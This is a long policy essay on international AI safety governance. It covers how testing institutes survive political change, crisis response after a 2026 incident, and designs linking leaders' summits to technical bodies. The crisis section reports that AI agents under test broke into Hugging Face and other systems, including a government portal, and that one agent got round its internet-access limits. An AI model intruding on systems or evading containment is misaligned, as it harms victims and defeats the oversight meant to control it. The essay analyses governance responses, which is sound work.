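These examples show only that the research survived, not that it grew. The scientists held three dialogues in the fifteen months before Trump returned to office and only two in the longer period after that. Li's essay was a runner-up in a student competition and lists events without measuring how much cooperation there was. Its comparison with climate diplomacy is more persuasive. American and Chinese climate talks depended on senior politicians and shrank when Trump withdrew support in his first term, whereas the AI dialogues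 never had that support.

This independence also means that governments can ignore the results. Li acknowledges that there is no mechanism for incorporating the glossary's definitions into NIST's standards, and that the Americans who attend the dialogues seldom mix with those who advise Congress on AI. Trump and Xi published no definition of human involvement after their Shenzhen meeting, although experts from their countries had spent years on shared terms for AI in national security. Chinese institutions are closer to their government, which may help their research reach officials, but this closeness also makes foreign partners wonder whether a colleague's opinion is independent.

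### Four possible protections

A neutral name is the easiest protection to adopt, and it works best against partisan hostility. It probably made it easier for the Trump administration to keep an institute that its predecessor had created, and for American officials to stay in the network. But it did not prevent the reported order to stop publishing. New vocabulary can also change the work. If a mandate lists only security, a researcher who wants to study discrimination has to justify including it. A body that renames itself should list the subjects it will continue to test, so that outsiders can see whether it drops any.

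A basis in law is harder to obtain. The American institute had none, so a cabinet secretary could change its name and purpose by announcement. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that writing the centre into law would help stop a hostile administration from scrapping it. The article also describes White House officials pulling AI policy in different directions, which is a good reason to settle the centre's duties in advance.

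How well a law protects the centre depends on what it requires. Many of the federal bodies that Peters and Hogwood counted had a basis in law, and governments still replaced or abolished them. A law that only required the centre to exist would not have stopped anyone from ordering it to keep its results secret. Such an order would have been much harder to give if the law had required the centre to publish, with exceptions for dangerous details. In June 2026 members of Congress were still drafting legislation. A text from the House Science Committee (2026) dealt with the centre's director and a possible study of its powers, funding and place in the Commerce Department.

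Multi-year funding protects a body's capacity better than its independence. Britain's institute was promised funding until 2030, but the government narrowed its mandate anyway. The American centre still depends on annual budgets, but its funding rose slightly under an administration that disliked its old name. The think tank IFP puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan.

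That is still far too little for the work the government has assigned to the centre. IFP estimates that even a minimal version would need $26 million a year. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Downs noticed the same pattern in American anti-poverty programmes, which continued after the public lost interest, but with much less money than they needed.

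Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that another draft bill would authorize three years of funding for the centre. But authorization only permits spending, and Congress would normally still have to provide the money each year.

Finally, several countries can share the work, so that no single government can end it. This has worked fairly well for the network, whose joint testing continued without the American institute. The scientists' dialogues spread the work more widely by meeting in Britain, China and Italy. But sharing helps little if every government loses interest at once, and other countries cannot easily replace the American institute's relationships with American AI companies.

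Technical work that involves many countries can still depend on one. Britain coordinates the network and provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, so a hostile British government could disrupt both. The network could reduce that risk cheaply by rotating its coordinator and keeping copies of its software and data in several countries. Moving the report's secretariat would be harder, because another government would have to pay for it.

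### Whether technical work hides political choices

Even a well-protected body might be objectionable if it makes political choices that voters cannot see. Peter Burnham's *New Labour and the Politics of Depoliticisation* (2001) argues that governments hand decisions to experts to distance themselves from the consequences, while often keeping control over the results. In 1997, for example, Britain's new Labour government let the Bank of England set interest rates. Ministers still chose the inflation target, but voters who disliked a rate rise could now blame the Bank.

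Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller's *Depoliticisation* (2006) describes three tactics that governments use to depoliticise an issue. They can delegate decisions to an institution, bind themselves to a rule, or persuade people that the matter is no longer open to political choice. The paper suggests that these tactics move the politics to another arena rather than end it.

All three tactics appear in AI policy. A government can give testing to an institute and use a score to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards, though someone first has to choose the test and the passing mark. The phrase "demonstrable risks" is closer to persuasion, because it makes the choice of what to study sound like a matter of evidence. Rachovitsa objects that a risk remains speculative until somebody studies it. An institute that may study only risks others have already demonstrated will never discover that it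 was wrong to ignore the rest.

Supporters of technical bodies accept part of this criticism. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientists can depoliticize discussions because they rely on evidence and are more comfortable admitting uncertainty than politicians are. But it warns that scientists have political biases too, and that policymakers can co-opt experts, reinterpret their findings or blame them. Countries also disagree on what "safety" means. China, for example, defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty and social stability.

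The best reply is that some of the work is factual. Ministers could not have corrected Singapore's first score for Llama by debating it. Moving this work to a summit would also not make it more democratic. At the Paris summit, the host and a few powerful governments decided how much attention safety would get, and voters had no more say in that decision than they have in the contents of a testing manual.

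The reply is weaker on which risks to test and how much danger to accept, because these are political choices. Technical bodies can reduce the problem by publishing who chose the test topics and what they left out, and by reporting results without declaring a model acceptable. An institute could also ask its minister or legislature to approve a public list of topics every year. That would make the political choice visible, but a hostile minister could use the annual approval to shorten the list.

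### Whether obscurity is an advantage

The case for technical bodies assumes that a low profile keeps them out of trouble, but the American institute also seems to have needed people who would notice if something went wrong. Large AI companies already supported it in 2024. In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, told a House hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). When reports emerged that June that it had to stop publishing, Senator Budd complained to two officials, including Kratsios.

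*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) shows how a conservative could defend CAISI's work, by presenting publication as a way to maintain America's competitive edge. Budd could make that argument only because CAISI had already published findings he considered useful.

Peters and Hogwood argue more generally that once a government body exists, its employees and the people it serves have something to lose, and they can resist changes that would have met no opposition before. Even if most voters have never heard of a testing institute, its defenders might include companies that want a single contact in government, buyers who consult its results and security officials who rely on its warnings.

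Such defenders have their own priorities, however. Budd was defending American competitiveness, and companies that value the centre as a convenient partner may not want it to publish an embarrassing result. Neither Budd nor these companies have an obvious reason to defend the centre's work with Kenya or Japan. The network is more exposed than its member institutes because few people outside them depend on it directly. That could change if auditors and the companies that hire them came to rely on its guidance for independent evaluators.

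## Responding to a crisis

Governments in an emergency cannot wait for a testing network to finish its guidance or for the next summit to open. A response involves at least four jobs: finding out what happened, warning others, stopping the harm, and changing the rules to prevent a repetition. Someone with the power to do one of these may have no power to do the others. This weakens the argument, made by supporters of leader-level venues, that only a head of government can respond because nobody else can commit a whole country within hours.

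The best test so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The table counts days from 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

| Day | Date in 2026 | Event | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The company |
| 4 | 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | The company |
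| 33 | 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | The company |
| 41 | 26 August | OpenAI and independent investigators publish their findings | The company and two non-profit groups |
| 65–66 | 19–20 September | American and Chinese negotiators discuss AI | A treasury secretary and a vice premier |
| 69 | 23 September | The UN Security Council discusses AI | Foreign ministers, ambassadors and company heads |
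| 71 | 25 September | The White House announces an incident channel and a dialogue with China | Two presidents |
| 120 | 13 November | EU leaders discuss AI in Dublin | Heads of 27 governments |
| 126 | 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Two presidents |
| 130 | 23 November | The UN and Barbados hold a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown | The UN secretary-general, a prime minister, ministers, diplomats and experts |

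### Finding out what happened

Hugging Face was the victim, but OpenAI held the records of what its agents had done. OpenAI concluded on day 4 that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which it published on day 41. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, published investigations the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

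A head of government could not have sped up the review of the records. But the outside investigators would have had little to examine without OpenAI's cooperation, and a company that feared prosecution might refuse to cooperate. In most countries, a court, a regulator or a legislature would then have to compel it.

Four days might also be too long if the victim were a rival government. In an essay quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. On the July timetable, an American official could have told Beijing in the first four days only that Washington had not ordered the intrusion, because OpenAI did not yet know who or what was responsible.

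In a crisis, many governments would have to rely on others to tell them what had happened. Before the Bridgetown summit, a UN official said that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, Mediafax reported. There are roughly 25 low-income countries, so most of them have no team. Leaders at a summit could fund more teams, but they would have to do so years before anyone needed them.

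### Warning others

Hugging Face warned everybody at once by disclosing the attack, and it did not need a government's permission. A public warning would be less suitable if an American company's AI agents had entered a Chinese power station. The American government might not want to announce it, and China might not believe the explanation. The two governments would need a private line set up in advance.

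UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led their countries' first AI dialogue in September. It took place during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. On 21 September, Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the two sides had agreed to create a hotline and would meet again in November.

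Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House published the terms on the night of 25 September. The terms provided for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry published similar terms, so this agreement is better documented than the unwritten one on military decisions that followed in Shenzhen.

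The presidents therefore endorsed what their negotiators had largely agreed on several days earlier. This suggests that leaders don't have to do the work themselves, but it doesn't show that the negotiators could have managed without them. A treasury secretary could hardly have promised national-security warnings to the country's main rival if the president objected, and the approaching state visit gave both sides a deadline.

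The promised direct channel for reporting serious incidents is still hard to rely on. Bessent described it in a speech on 10 November, but VOA noted that he did not say whether it was operating. A week later, no public statement had explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There is no public evidence that either side has used or tested the channel.

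The missing details are mostly technical. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account with links to China's state broadcaster, set out what negotiators still had to settle. It cited someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short in September. The two governments had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one of them failed to report. They also needed common definitions of a major risk and a serious loss of control. Presidents can order officials to write these definitions, but specialists will have to work out what they should contain.

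The next exchange was due by the end of November. UDN reported that both governments had confirmed it for the 27th, but its report is the only source for that date. It remains unconfirmed whether the exchange took place.

A channel that two leaders have approved can also close when relations deteriorate. Officers from the United States and China hold regular talks under a 1998 agreement to reduce the risk of accidents between the two countries' armed forces at sea and in the air. According to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*, China suspended these talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. The channel was closed for 20 months because of a dispute that had nothing to do with the officers' work.

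The AI channel could be suspended too, and the risk would be greatest during a dispute, when a false suspicion of attack would also be most dangerous. Assigning the channel to technical staff would not protect it, since the maritime talks were already among working officers. The two presidents could instead agree that neither will suspend incident warnings in response to an unrelated dispute. That would be a difficult commitment, because suspending talks is an easy way to show displeasure, and only the leaders could make it believable.

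### Stopping the harm

The companies were the first to stop anything. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had identified them. On day 22 it said it had paused work on an unreleased model that did not meet its strengthened controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). On day 33 it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on day 46. All of this happened before the Security Council met or the two presidents agreed on a channel.

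The companies could act first because they controlled the agents and the computers the agents ran on. They also had little to lose by stopping a test that had gone wrong. Pausing training is a bigger sacrifice, but two weeks is short, and each company could decide for itself when to resume.

Despite these measures, another OpenAI agent got round the limits on its internet access on day 66, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that training run and then announced a much wider pause. The Straits Times reports that the company also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. OpenAI still decided what to switch off, even though a foreign government was now among those affected.

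A voluntary pause would be no use if a developer denied that its model was dangerous. In some places, officials could then step in without involving a head of government. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model and can fine it for refusing. A government without such a law would have to find another legal power or pass a new law during the emergency.

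Stopping an agent is harder if it runs on computers that its developer does not control. Police may have to ask police in another country to seize a server, which they can do through existing arrangements if the two governments cooperate. Nobody can reliably recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

A leader is most clearly needed when stopping the harm would itself do serious damage. Suppose AI agents had spread through a data centre that also served hospitals and a payment system. Security officials might want to switch it off at once, while the health and finance ministries objected. Somebody would have to choose between them and answer for patients harmed by the decision. Promises made outside a crisis raise the same problem of authority over several ministries, but governments then have months to settle it instead of hours.

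### Changing the rules

The case for leaders looks strongest when new rules are needed, but about two months of meetings produced almost none. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had declared before the Security Council met that AI must remain under human control. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. By November, 32 countries and the European Commission had signed the declaration, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The most important signatures would have been those of the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, but both countries pursued their own talks instead.

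France convened the Security Council session on 23 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the members. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Altman and Amodei asked countries to set safeguards on the technology their own companies were building. Amodei wanted governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to establish common testing standards. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the company heads were right and promised to make the subject central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

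The United States refused. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain AI with new global governance structures. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said that countries should be free to choose their own AI technology and warned against forming rival blocs, but he did not ask for common limits either.

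Kratsios was repeating the president's position. Aguirre notes that Trump, in his own speech at the UN the day before, had rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A more senior American representative at the Council would therefore have given the same answer. The United States and China can each veto a Council resolution, so the session could not have produced binding rules over either's objection.

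Two days later the United States accepted a dialogue with China on the same risks. According to Stan, Kratsios explained the difference by saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The American government was willing to exchange warnings with a rival, which barely limited its freedom of action, but not to let other countries constrain its companies. Anyone taking a safety proposal to Washington should probably describe it as an exchange between two governments, if that description is honest.

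Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) reported that the leaders of all 27 EU countries gathered in Dublin. Ukraine became a second major topic shortly before the meeting, and much of the discussion about AI concerned money. According to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen expected about €30 billion for seven very large computing centres and estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment to be technologically independent.

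The leaders also discussed cybersecurity and the safety of advanced systems, but adopted no new rule or emergency procedure. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that António Costa named the G7, the G20 and the UN as places where the EU could promote international standards. The United States belongs to all three, and Stan reports that it had already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

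Six days after Dublin, Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the sidelines of a regional summit in Shenzhen, with Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio accompanying Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials had suggested the two presidents would bring the hotline closer to operation. The Chinese account, summarized in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, promised greater cooperation on AI but gave no details of how one side would warn the other. The presidents probably could not settle those details in an hour, with trade, chips and Iran also on the agenda.

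The Bridgetown summit was almost the reverse of the one in Dublin, since it dealt mainly with safety but few of those present could commit a government. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted it with António Guterres, who had five weeks left as UN secretary-general. The organisers expected ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts and the heads of several AI safety institutes. More than 250 people attended, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026).

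The organisers had not planned a negotiated result, and they left military uses of AI off the agenda. The summit called for more investment in the AI abilities of poorer countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

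Still, parts of the proposal would help in the next emergency. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), Guterres wanted countries to use common terms and comparable tests, report near misses, and share what they learned from serious incidents. Experts could develop all of this without a treaty. But governments would have to decide to disclose embarrassing incidents, and nobody in Bridgetown could make the American or Chinese government do so.

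### Whether July caused the meetings

The order of events does not prove that the attack led governments to act. World leaders gather at the UN every September, and the leaders of Pacific economies meet every autumn. Xi's visit to Washington returned Trump's May visit to Beijing. Most of these leaders would have met even if OpenAI's agents had never left their test.

The attack could more easily have affected what they discussed. Without it, the head of Hugging Face would very likely not have addressed the Security Council. Bessent mentioned out-of-control agents when he described the purpose of the hotline, which is also fairly good evidence of the attack's influence. Trump's accord with six AI companies on day 75 came soon after the attack, but it also followed public appeals from company heads to slow down, so the two influences are difficult to separate.

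The evidence is weaker for Dublin and Bridgetown. The passages newspapers quoted from Costa's letter to EU leaders did not mention a particular incident. In Bridgetown, Guterres cited cyberattacks, but also technological outages and the warnings of AI developers. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN in September, up from three in 2017, but that comparison cannot show how much of the increase happened after July.

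If the events of July did lead leaders to take up the subject, they needed about ten weeks to reach any agreement with China. That would be quick for diplomacy but too slow to contain a system that was still causing harm.

### How central banks responded in 2008

The 2008 financial crisis shows how much officials can do before leaders meet. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September, and banks in other countries struggled to borrow dollars. The US Federal Reserve had already opened currency swap lines with the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank in December 2007. These gave the two central banks dollars to lend to their own banks, in exchange for euros and Swiss francs. Three days after Lehman's collapse, the Federal Reserve extended the arrangement to the central banks of Britain, Japan and Canada. On 8 October it cut interest rates jointly with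 five other central banks. The G20 leaders held their first summit in Washington on 14 November, 60 days after the collapse.

The leaders could offer things that central bankers could not. They promised not to raise new barriers to trade or investment for a year, and they called for large developing economies to join the Financial Stability Forum, a body for coordinating financial regulation that richer countries had dominated. The trade promise was weak. By March 2009, according to World Bank economists, 17 of the 20 members had introduced measures that restricted trade. The forum's wider membership lasted longer. Brazil, China, India and others joined that spring, and the forum became the Financial Stability Board.

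AI safety institutes are less equipped to respond to a crisis than central banks were. The Federal Reserve had legal authority to make the swaps, the ability to create the dollars, and foreign partners its staff had dealt with for years. The institutes have the working relationships but mostly lack the legal powers and the means to stop anything. Even central banks could not rescue insolvent banks with public money on their own. In the United States, Congress had to approve the $700 billion that the Treasury requested. The comparison therefore supports giving officials powers before a crisis, but it is much weaker evidence that technical bodies can cope with one as they are now.

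### What has to exist before a crisis

A government needs a list of people to call in a crisis. The developer will often be the first to learn what its agents have done, so the list should start with the people at each company who can read the records and stop a system at any hour. It should then include the national testing institute, the agencies that handle cyberattacks, the leader's office and their counterparts abroad. The institutes' network already gives its ten members some of these contacts, but none in China.

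Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that one of the real questions about the American-Chinese hotline was who would sit at each end. Someone who can read an agent's records may have no authority to share them, while a diplomat with that authority may not understand them. Each end probably needs both people on duty. It would also need someone with standing approval to send a short holding message, such as a statement that the government did not order an attack and is investigating.

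The people on duty then need to know when to wake a leader. An example with invented numbers shows why one threshold is not enough. Suppose a needless warning to a foreign duty officer does 1 unit of harm, in wasted work and embarrassment, while staying silent about a dangerous incident does 50 units. If *p* is the probability that the incident is dangerous, the expected harm is 50*p* from silence and 1 − *p* from a warning. Warning is better once *p* exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

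A false alarm does more harm when it reaches a head of government. It may start military preparations, and a leader who has sat through several may ignore the next one. If the harm is 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 10/60, or about 17%. Under these assumptions, officials should warn one another about many incidents that never reach their leaders. Most warnings near the 2% threshold would also be false, so both governments should agree in advance not to treat a warning as an accusation or an admission of fault.

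Officials cannot calculate such probabilities during an emergency, so the thresholds have to be based on things they can observe. A plan might require officials to call another country's duty officer whenever an agent enters a system there without permission. It might require them to call the leader if the system belongs to a government or supplies power or water, or if the developer has failed to stop the agent within an hour. Technical staff can say which of these signs are reliable. The leader should approve the list personally, because it determines which decisions others will make without the leader.

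Finally, the people on the list have to practise. The American and Chinese armed forces offer a modest precedent. They use an international code of standard signals and safety procedures for unplanned encounters at sea, and officers from both countries review how they have applied it every year. Captains who already know the signals can use them without waiting for political leaders to negotiate.

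An AI exercise could use the July case but make the victim a Chinese ministry instead of an American company. The participants would have to get the records from the developer, decide what they could share, and send a message that the other side understood and believed. They might discover that the developer's lawyers would not release the records, or that nobody in Beijing answered the line at night. The most useful thing to measure would be how long a credible explanation took to arrive, since in July even the developer needed four days after the disclosure to find one.

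## Joining leaders' meetings to technical bodies

Crisis plans need leaders to approve them and specialists to write and rehearse them. Much of the safety work that governments do between crises also needs both groups, so several proposals try to connect summits to technical bodies. The proposals differ on who attends, who controls the agenda and what happens between meetings. India tried its own very large-scale arrangement in New Delhi in February 2026.

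### The two-track proposal

Velasco and colleagues published the most detailed design in January 2025, a month before the Paris summit. They would divide the summit series into two tracks. The first would cover the governance of advanced AI, including cross-border risks, and the second would cover public-interest uses of AI. Governments would concentrate their political declarations on the first track, while a much wider group of countries could join the second.

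Countries might qualify for the first track through their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, concentration of experts or regulation. The memo suggests sixteen members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leading AI companies would also take part, though only as observers if governments wanted to keep membership for themselves.

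This core group would work through five linked arrangements:

- Leaders would make decisions and announcements at an annual summit.
- Ministers and technical experts would meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises, discuss new science and prepare the next summit.
- A small secretariat would stay in place from one summit to the next, alongside staff whom each host appointed.
- A steering committee of core members would keep a plan for several years and set the first track's agenda, leaving the second track's to the host.
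- Core members would bid to host, with regions taking turns, and would choose the winner two years ahead. The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate with one another.

Seven of the 20 companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul had not published one by around the time of the Paris summit, when the frameworks were due. A secretariat could have kept a list of which companies had published, and ministers could have asked the others for drafts in the autumn of 2024, when there was still time to write them.

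But the memo leaves each host with final authority over what its summit delivers. The French government could have accepted the committee's agenda and still kept safety out of the final text. Velasco and colleagues made this concession because leaders invest more in a summit they can shape, and governments might stay away if the rules constrained them. They also think sustained political will matters more than any particular structure. That is probably right, but it means the structure would be weakest when the series most needed it, under a host who had lost interest.

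The more common objection is that the first track would exclude most of the world. The suggested list has no member from Africa or Latin America. It omits Kenya, which belongs to the institutes' network, and Brazil, which helped lead the safety work in New Delhi. It also omits Switzerland, and since only core members could bid to host, the Geneva summit could not take place under the proposal as written.

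Velasco defended using a small group, telling Transformer that it would make no sense to discuss signs of rogue behaviour in a particular new model with every country. That is a good argument for keeping test results within a small group. It is a weaker argument for letting the group decide how much danger is acceptable, because countries outside it would share the danger.

Capability is also a poor guide to which countries should be core members. A United Nations scientific panel estimated in its first report that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The other fourteen core members share the remaining 10% or so with every other country. By that measure, Spain's claim to a seat is not obviously better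 than Brazil's. Adding a few guests from each region would make the group fairer with little downside, and the memo considers a version in which the host invites guests to join a permanent core.

### Three rival designs

Writing in her own name before the Paris summit, Velasco proposed a simpler plan in *The AI Summit Series*: summit organisers should align the agenda closely with the work of the AI safety institutes. The institutes would supply expertise, and the summits would help them agree on research priorities, data sharing and common tests. Later, the summits might support a joint framework for responding quickly to new risks. A three-to-five-year strategy, along with working groups that continued between summits, would keep successive hosts working towards the same goals.

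Velasco's case is that senior ministers and company heads cannot attend every AI meeting, so they need a reason to choose this one. The number of competing meetings has grown since she wrote. Tanner and colleagues recount that within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, G7 leaders met AI executives, the UN held two large AI meetings and a related forum in Geneva, and China hosted a conference in Shanghai. There, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization proposed by China.

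No host has to follow Velasco's plan, and when she wrote, the French organisers had already placed safety inside one of five workstreams. An agenda built around the institutes could also put off China, which has no institute in the network. Velasco and colleagues raise this problem in their memo. It is serious because China's presence at Bletchley is counted among the summit series' main achievements.

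Chatham House proposes starting in small groups and taking the results to large gatherings later, which it calls "splintering to scale". This avoids depending on a summit host during the early work, but it risks delay. Chatham House warned in February 2026 that a global AI crisis might arrive before effective international governance did. Five months later, Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. The attack came well before any small group's solution had reached a large gathering and become a common rule, though it was not the global crisis Chatham House feared.

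Chatham House expects consensus-building states such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland to champion the results. But none of them could make a larger power adopt a test, so scientists might publish an excellent one and still wait years for ministers elsewhere to ask for it.

The third argument is that governments should keep the series going even when it achieves little, so that a forum exists when something goes wrong. The G20 gives this some support. Its finance ministers had met since 1999, so when leaders needed a meeting in autumn 2008, they could use its existing membership.

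The events of July 2026 are less encouraging. The AI summit series was not due to meet until the following June, and governments responded mainly through other forums, taking up AI at the Security Council, in talks between Washington and Beijing, in Dublin and in Bridgetown. If the series lapsed, a replacement might not take long to organise, since Rishi Sunak held the Bletchley summit less than five months after announcing it. Keeping the series alive may therefore save governments a few months after a disaster, if they use it at all.

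Empty meetings also take up time that officials could use for other work, and they let a government appear to be dealing with a problem that it is ignoring. The argument for keeping the forum would be much stronger if the previous, current and next hosts could call an emergency session within, say, two weeks. Without such a rule, the forum can do little between scheduled meetings.

### The United Nations' version

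The UN General Assembly has linked scientists and politicians by creating a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's reports. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, leads the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. They declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicize the evidence.

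The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, and La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that several thousand people from more than 170 countries did. Open participation answers the complaint about exclusion, but a universal meeting might not concentrate on frontier AI. Tanner and colleagues report that, in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building countries' own abilities first, while most other groups put safety first.

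In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) propose building the whole international system around the UN. They led the work for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, with contributors from several Chinese technology companies. Yi Zeng also co-wrote the two-track memo, so people have not split into firm camps over the designs. But a UN-centred system would face opposition from the American government, which has rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

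The more immediate weakness is that the panel has a three-year remit, but the General Assembly has so far authorized only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Unless governments renew the dialogue, the panel's last report will come out after it has ended.

### New Delhi as a trial

The Indian organisers of the February 2026 summit set up seven working groups, which they called "chakras", under a very large leaders' meeting. The group on "Safe and Trusted AI" planned a shared collection of tools called the Trusted AI Commons and a "global governance framework for AI", according to Transformer.

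Transformer's article, published the week before the summit, argued that the summits' original purpose had been diluted. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, said that anyone with seven themes would do better to push one or two. Four months after the summit, Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, took the opposite view in Singh and Ravindran's *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), an interview published by the think tank Carnegie India. He argued that the press had overlooked a good deal of safety work.

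Who led that work matters because the summit's most detailed defence comes from Ravindran, who ran it. Transformer named only Brazil and Japan as co-chairs, but Nidhi Singh, who interviewed Ravindran, introduced him as the chair, with Brazil and Japan as his co-chairs. The notes published with the interview call him a co-chair too. India evidently had a leading role in the group.

Ravindran's main statistic does not settle the argument. According to the notes, more than 60% of the summit's events concerned safety, trust and cooperation across borders. But in the transcript, which Carnegie India generated with AI and warns may contain errors, his list also includes access to AI. The 60% might therefore include an event about getting cheap computing power to Indian universities, which would not show how much attention the summit gave to dangerous models.

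The group's two products are better evidence. The Commons is a repository of tests, testing procedures and advice, meant especially for countries with little money or data. A hospital in a poor country could use it to find a test suited to its patients and languages. Ravindran said Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the idea, and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, agreed to publicize the material. But governments did not commit enough money for the Commons to develop new tests. In June the organisers were still gathering material and had yet to announce the repository.

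The second product was a guidance note listing the issues that a national AI policy should address. Singh and Ravindran report that 22 countries endorsed it, but Ravindran said that almost none of them would have signed a prescriptive document. He also stressed that the note was "not a framework", although the organisers had promised a framework before the summit.

A separate set of company commitments developed in a similar way. Ravindran said companies agreed to publish measurements of how people use their AI systems, which could help a government see which jobs are changing. He acknowledged that the organisers kept the requirements light and that two companies still declined to sign.

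Both verdicts are partly right, because they concern different dangers. Ravindran's argument is reasonable for the safe use of AI in schools, hospitals and government offices, which the earlier summits had neglected. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a think tank, told Transformer that people working on AI safety had done badly at including poorer countries. The charge of dilution is justified for frontier AI, because neither product would help a government decide whether a company should release a model that can attack computer networks.

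As a trial of joining the two levels, New Delhi did worst on funding, where leaders should have been most useful. A small group without companies agreed on its products fairly smoothly, and Ravindran recalled no disagreement among the chairs over what to focus on. The group then needed money, which scientists cannot grant themselves, but the Commons did not get an adequate budget even though heads of government were present.

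### One cyber test from method to promise

Suppose the institutes want a shared test of whether a new model could carry out a serious cyberattack, to be used before the developer releases it. The work would have to pass from testers to ministers, then to leaders, and then back to testers, and it could stall along the way. The example is hypothetical, but all the obstacles below have parallels in the record.

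The heads of the institutes decide when the method is ready. They send ministers a short specification covering the tasks, the tools and time a model gets, the scoring, and how far results vary between institutes. They keep the hardest tasks secret. This handover can stall because the method always has another flaw to fix. The network's 2025 exercise turned up signs of faults in the test environment, and a cautious director could postpone the test every year for reasons like that. Sending a dated first version with its known faults listed would be better.

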